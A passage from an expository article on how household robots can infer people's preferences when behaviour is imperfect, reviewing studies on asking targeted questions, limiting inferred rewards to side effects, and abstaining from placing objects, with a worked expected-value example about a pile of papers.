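The guarantee also requires that a reward close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour in every environment. It would cover someone slightly mistaken about the task. If Alice wants her tap fixed but never touches it, she behaves like someone with the opposite preference, so the guarantee would probably not cover her.

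A household robot could still borrow the idea of changing the conditions by leaving a spanner and a new washer beside the tap, which would make the repair easier without pressing Alice to do it. If she then fixes the tap, she probably wanted it fixed all along. The robot learns less if she doesn't, since she may still be too busy.

### Asking about what the person may have overlooked

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the same ambiguity as the leaking tap, using the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was just paying attention to something else. Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own rationality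 parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(path))

Here, fᵢ is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much they attend to it. If βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it. A language model helps screen out features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then says which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

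*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, notes that this sends people back to a task they have already struggled with. The robot instead shows two paths that differ mainly in the neglected feature and asks which the person prefers. Before asking, it discards what it had inferred about that feature but keeps its conclusions about features the person taught well. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In the user study, discarding the unreliable conclusions helped, as did telling people which feature to focus on, and doing both helped more.

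Asking people to compare options suits those who have trouble acting on their preferences. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very suboptimal, even if they are equally reliable at comparing and demonstrating.

However, the variation test would probably miss a neglected tap. Alice leaves it alone every day, so her behaviour doesn't vary, and the robot would class the tap as something she attends to carefully. Varied behaviour suggests inattention when somebody is demonstrating a task, but people at home can neglect something as consistently as they look after it. The robot would need another reason to ask about the tap, such as knowing that most people want their taps to work.

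Questions also take up people's time. In the *EgoAsk* study, 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home and taught a robot about them. They either chose what to teach, answered the robot's questions afterwards, or answered questions through smart glasses as they worked. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three methods. People found it easier to know what the robot still needed to learn when it asked questions, and 11 of the 18 preferred being asked during the task. But some said the questions interrupted them, and others preferred to answer after they had finished.

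The wording of the robot's questions also matters. *EgoAsk* asks questions such as "What do you usually drink from it?", which suits a robot that has to fetch the right mug. But if a robot asked Bob where his scissors usually go, he would truthfully say the hall drawer. To learn whether he would rather keep them in the kitchen, the robot has to ask about his preference directly.

### Using the evidence only to leave things alone

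A robot could also treat the state of a home only as a reason not to disturb it. Shah and colleagues proposed something similar, which was to separate a person's tasks from the background conditions that person maintains. Under a stricter rule, the inferred reward would apply only to side effects and would never count against something Alice has asked for.

This rule would give Alice both a working tap and an unbroken vase, which no value of λ, the weight on her instructions, did in the earlier example. The robot would drop the inferred reward of −2 for a working tap, because she has asked for the repair, and keep the −1 for a broken vase. With λ at 0.5, the repair adds 0.5 and breaking the vase subtracts 1, so the robot fixes the tap and goes round the vase.

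The designer would still have to decide what counts as part of the task. To fix the tap, the robot has to shut off the water and empty the cupboard under the sink, and Alice's instruction mentions neither. The rule also doesn't help with a leak she hasn't noticed. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on homes with neglected chores.

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, a June 2026 study, tests a different kind of restraint, in which a robot can decide that an object shouldn't go anywhere in a room. A small model learns from a person's earlier arrangements of the room and either chooses a surface for each object or leaves it unplaced. When the small model's prediction is uncertain, a large language model makes the decision instead.

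The researchers built a benchmark of 5,784 test scenes for this purpose, with 30 simulated users who follow ten styles of organising. One style leaves out 72% of the objects the robot has to decide about, and another only 3%. In 1,992 of the scenes, some objects were put in the wrong place before the robot started. Existing methods struggled with these errors, with more complex rooms and with decisions to leave objects out. The new system did better overall than earlier methods based on language models, and made far fewer calls to a language model. The researchers describe these results as initial evidence.

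In this study, a robot that leaves an object unplaced is predicting the user's preferences, not holding back because it is unsure. The deliberate errors also differ from neglect, since a neglected pile of post would appear in the earlier arrangements too. Because a language model generated both the users and their rooms, the study can't show how the system would handle things that real people have forgotten.

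### A pile of papers

Suppose a pile of papers has been on Alice's kitchen table for six months. It may be her filing system, in which she knows roughly where everything is, or she may have forgotten about it. A robot that assumes she acts near-optimally would protect the pile and perhaps add to it. The other approaches would treat it differently:

| Approach | What the robot does | What it asks of people | How it can fail |
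|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged inference | Treats the six months as weak evidence and relies mostly on what people usually want | Nothing from Alice, but a designer has to choose the models and their weights | None of the models fits, perhaps because the pile is a flatmate's |
| A set of rewards with cautious planning | Looks for an action that is acceptable either way, such as straightening the pile without changing its order | Somebody has to set the limits or the level of caution | It leaves an unpaid bill where it is |
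| Gathering evidence | Asks Alice whether she still uses the pile | Her time and attention | She says she'll sort it out at the weekend, and doesn't |
| Restricted use | Dusts around the pile until she asks for something else | An instruction for every change | She never thinks to ask |

The value of asking depends on what might be in the pile. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Alice has forgotten it. Filing a forgotten pile leaves her 2 points better off, while filing one she still uses leaves her 10 points worse off. Filing it without asking would therefore leave her 6.4 points worse off on average. If the robot asks first and files the papers only if she has forgotten them, she gains 0.6 points on average, minus the bother of answering. If that bother is 0.5 points, asking gains her only 0.1, and the robot might as well leave the pile alone.

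But the robot might see a final demand from the electricity company among the papers. Reminding her might be worth 20 if she has forgotten it, so the average gain from asking is 5.5 after subtracting the bother. In that case the robot should mention the bill, which it can do without moving the papers.
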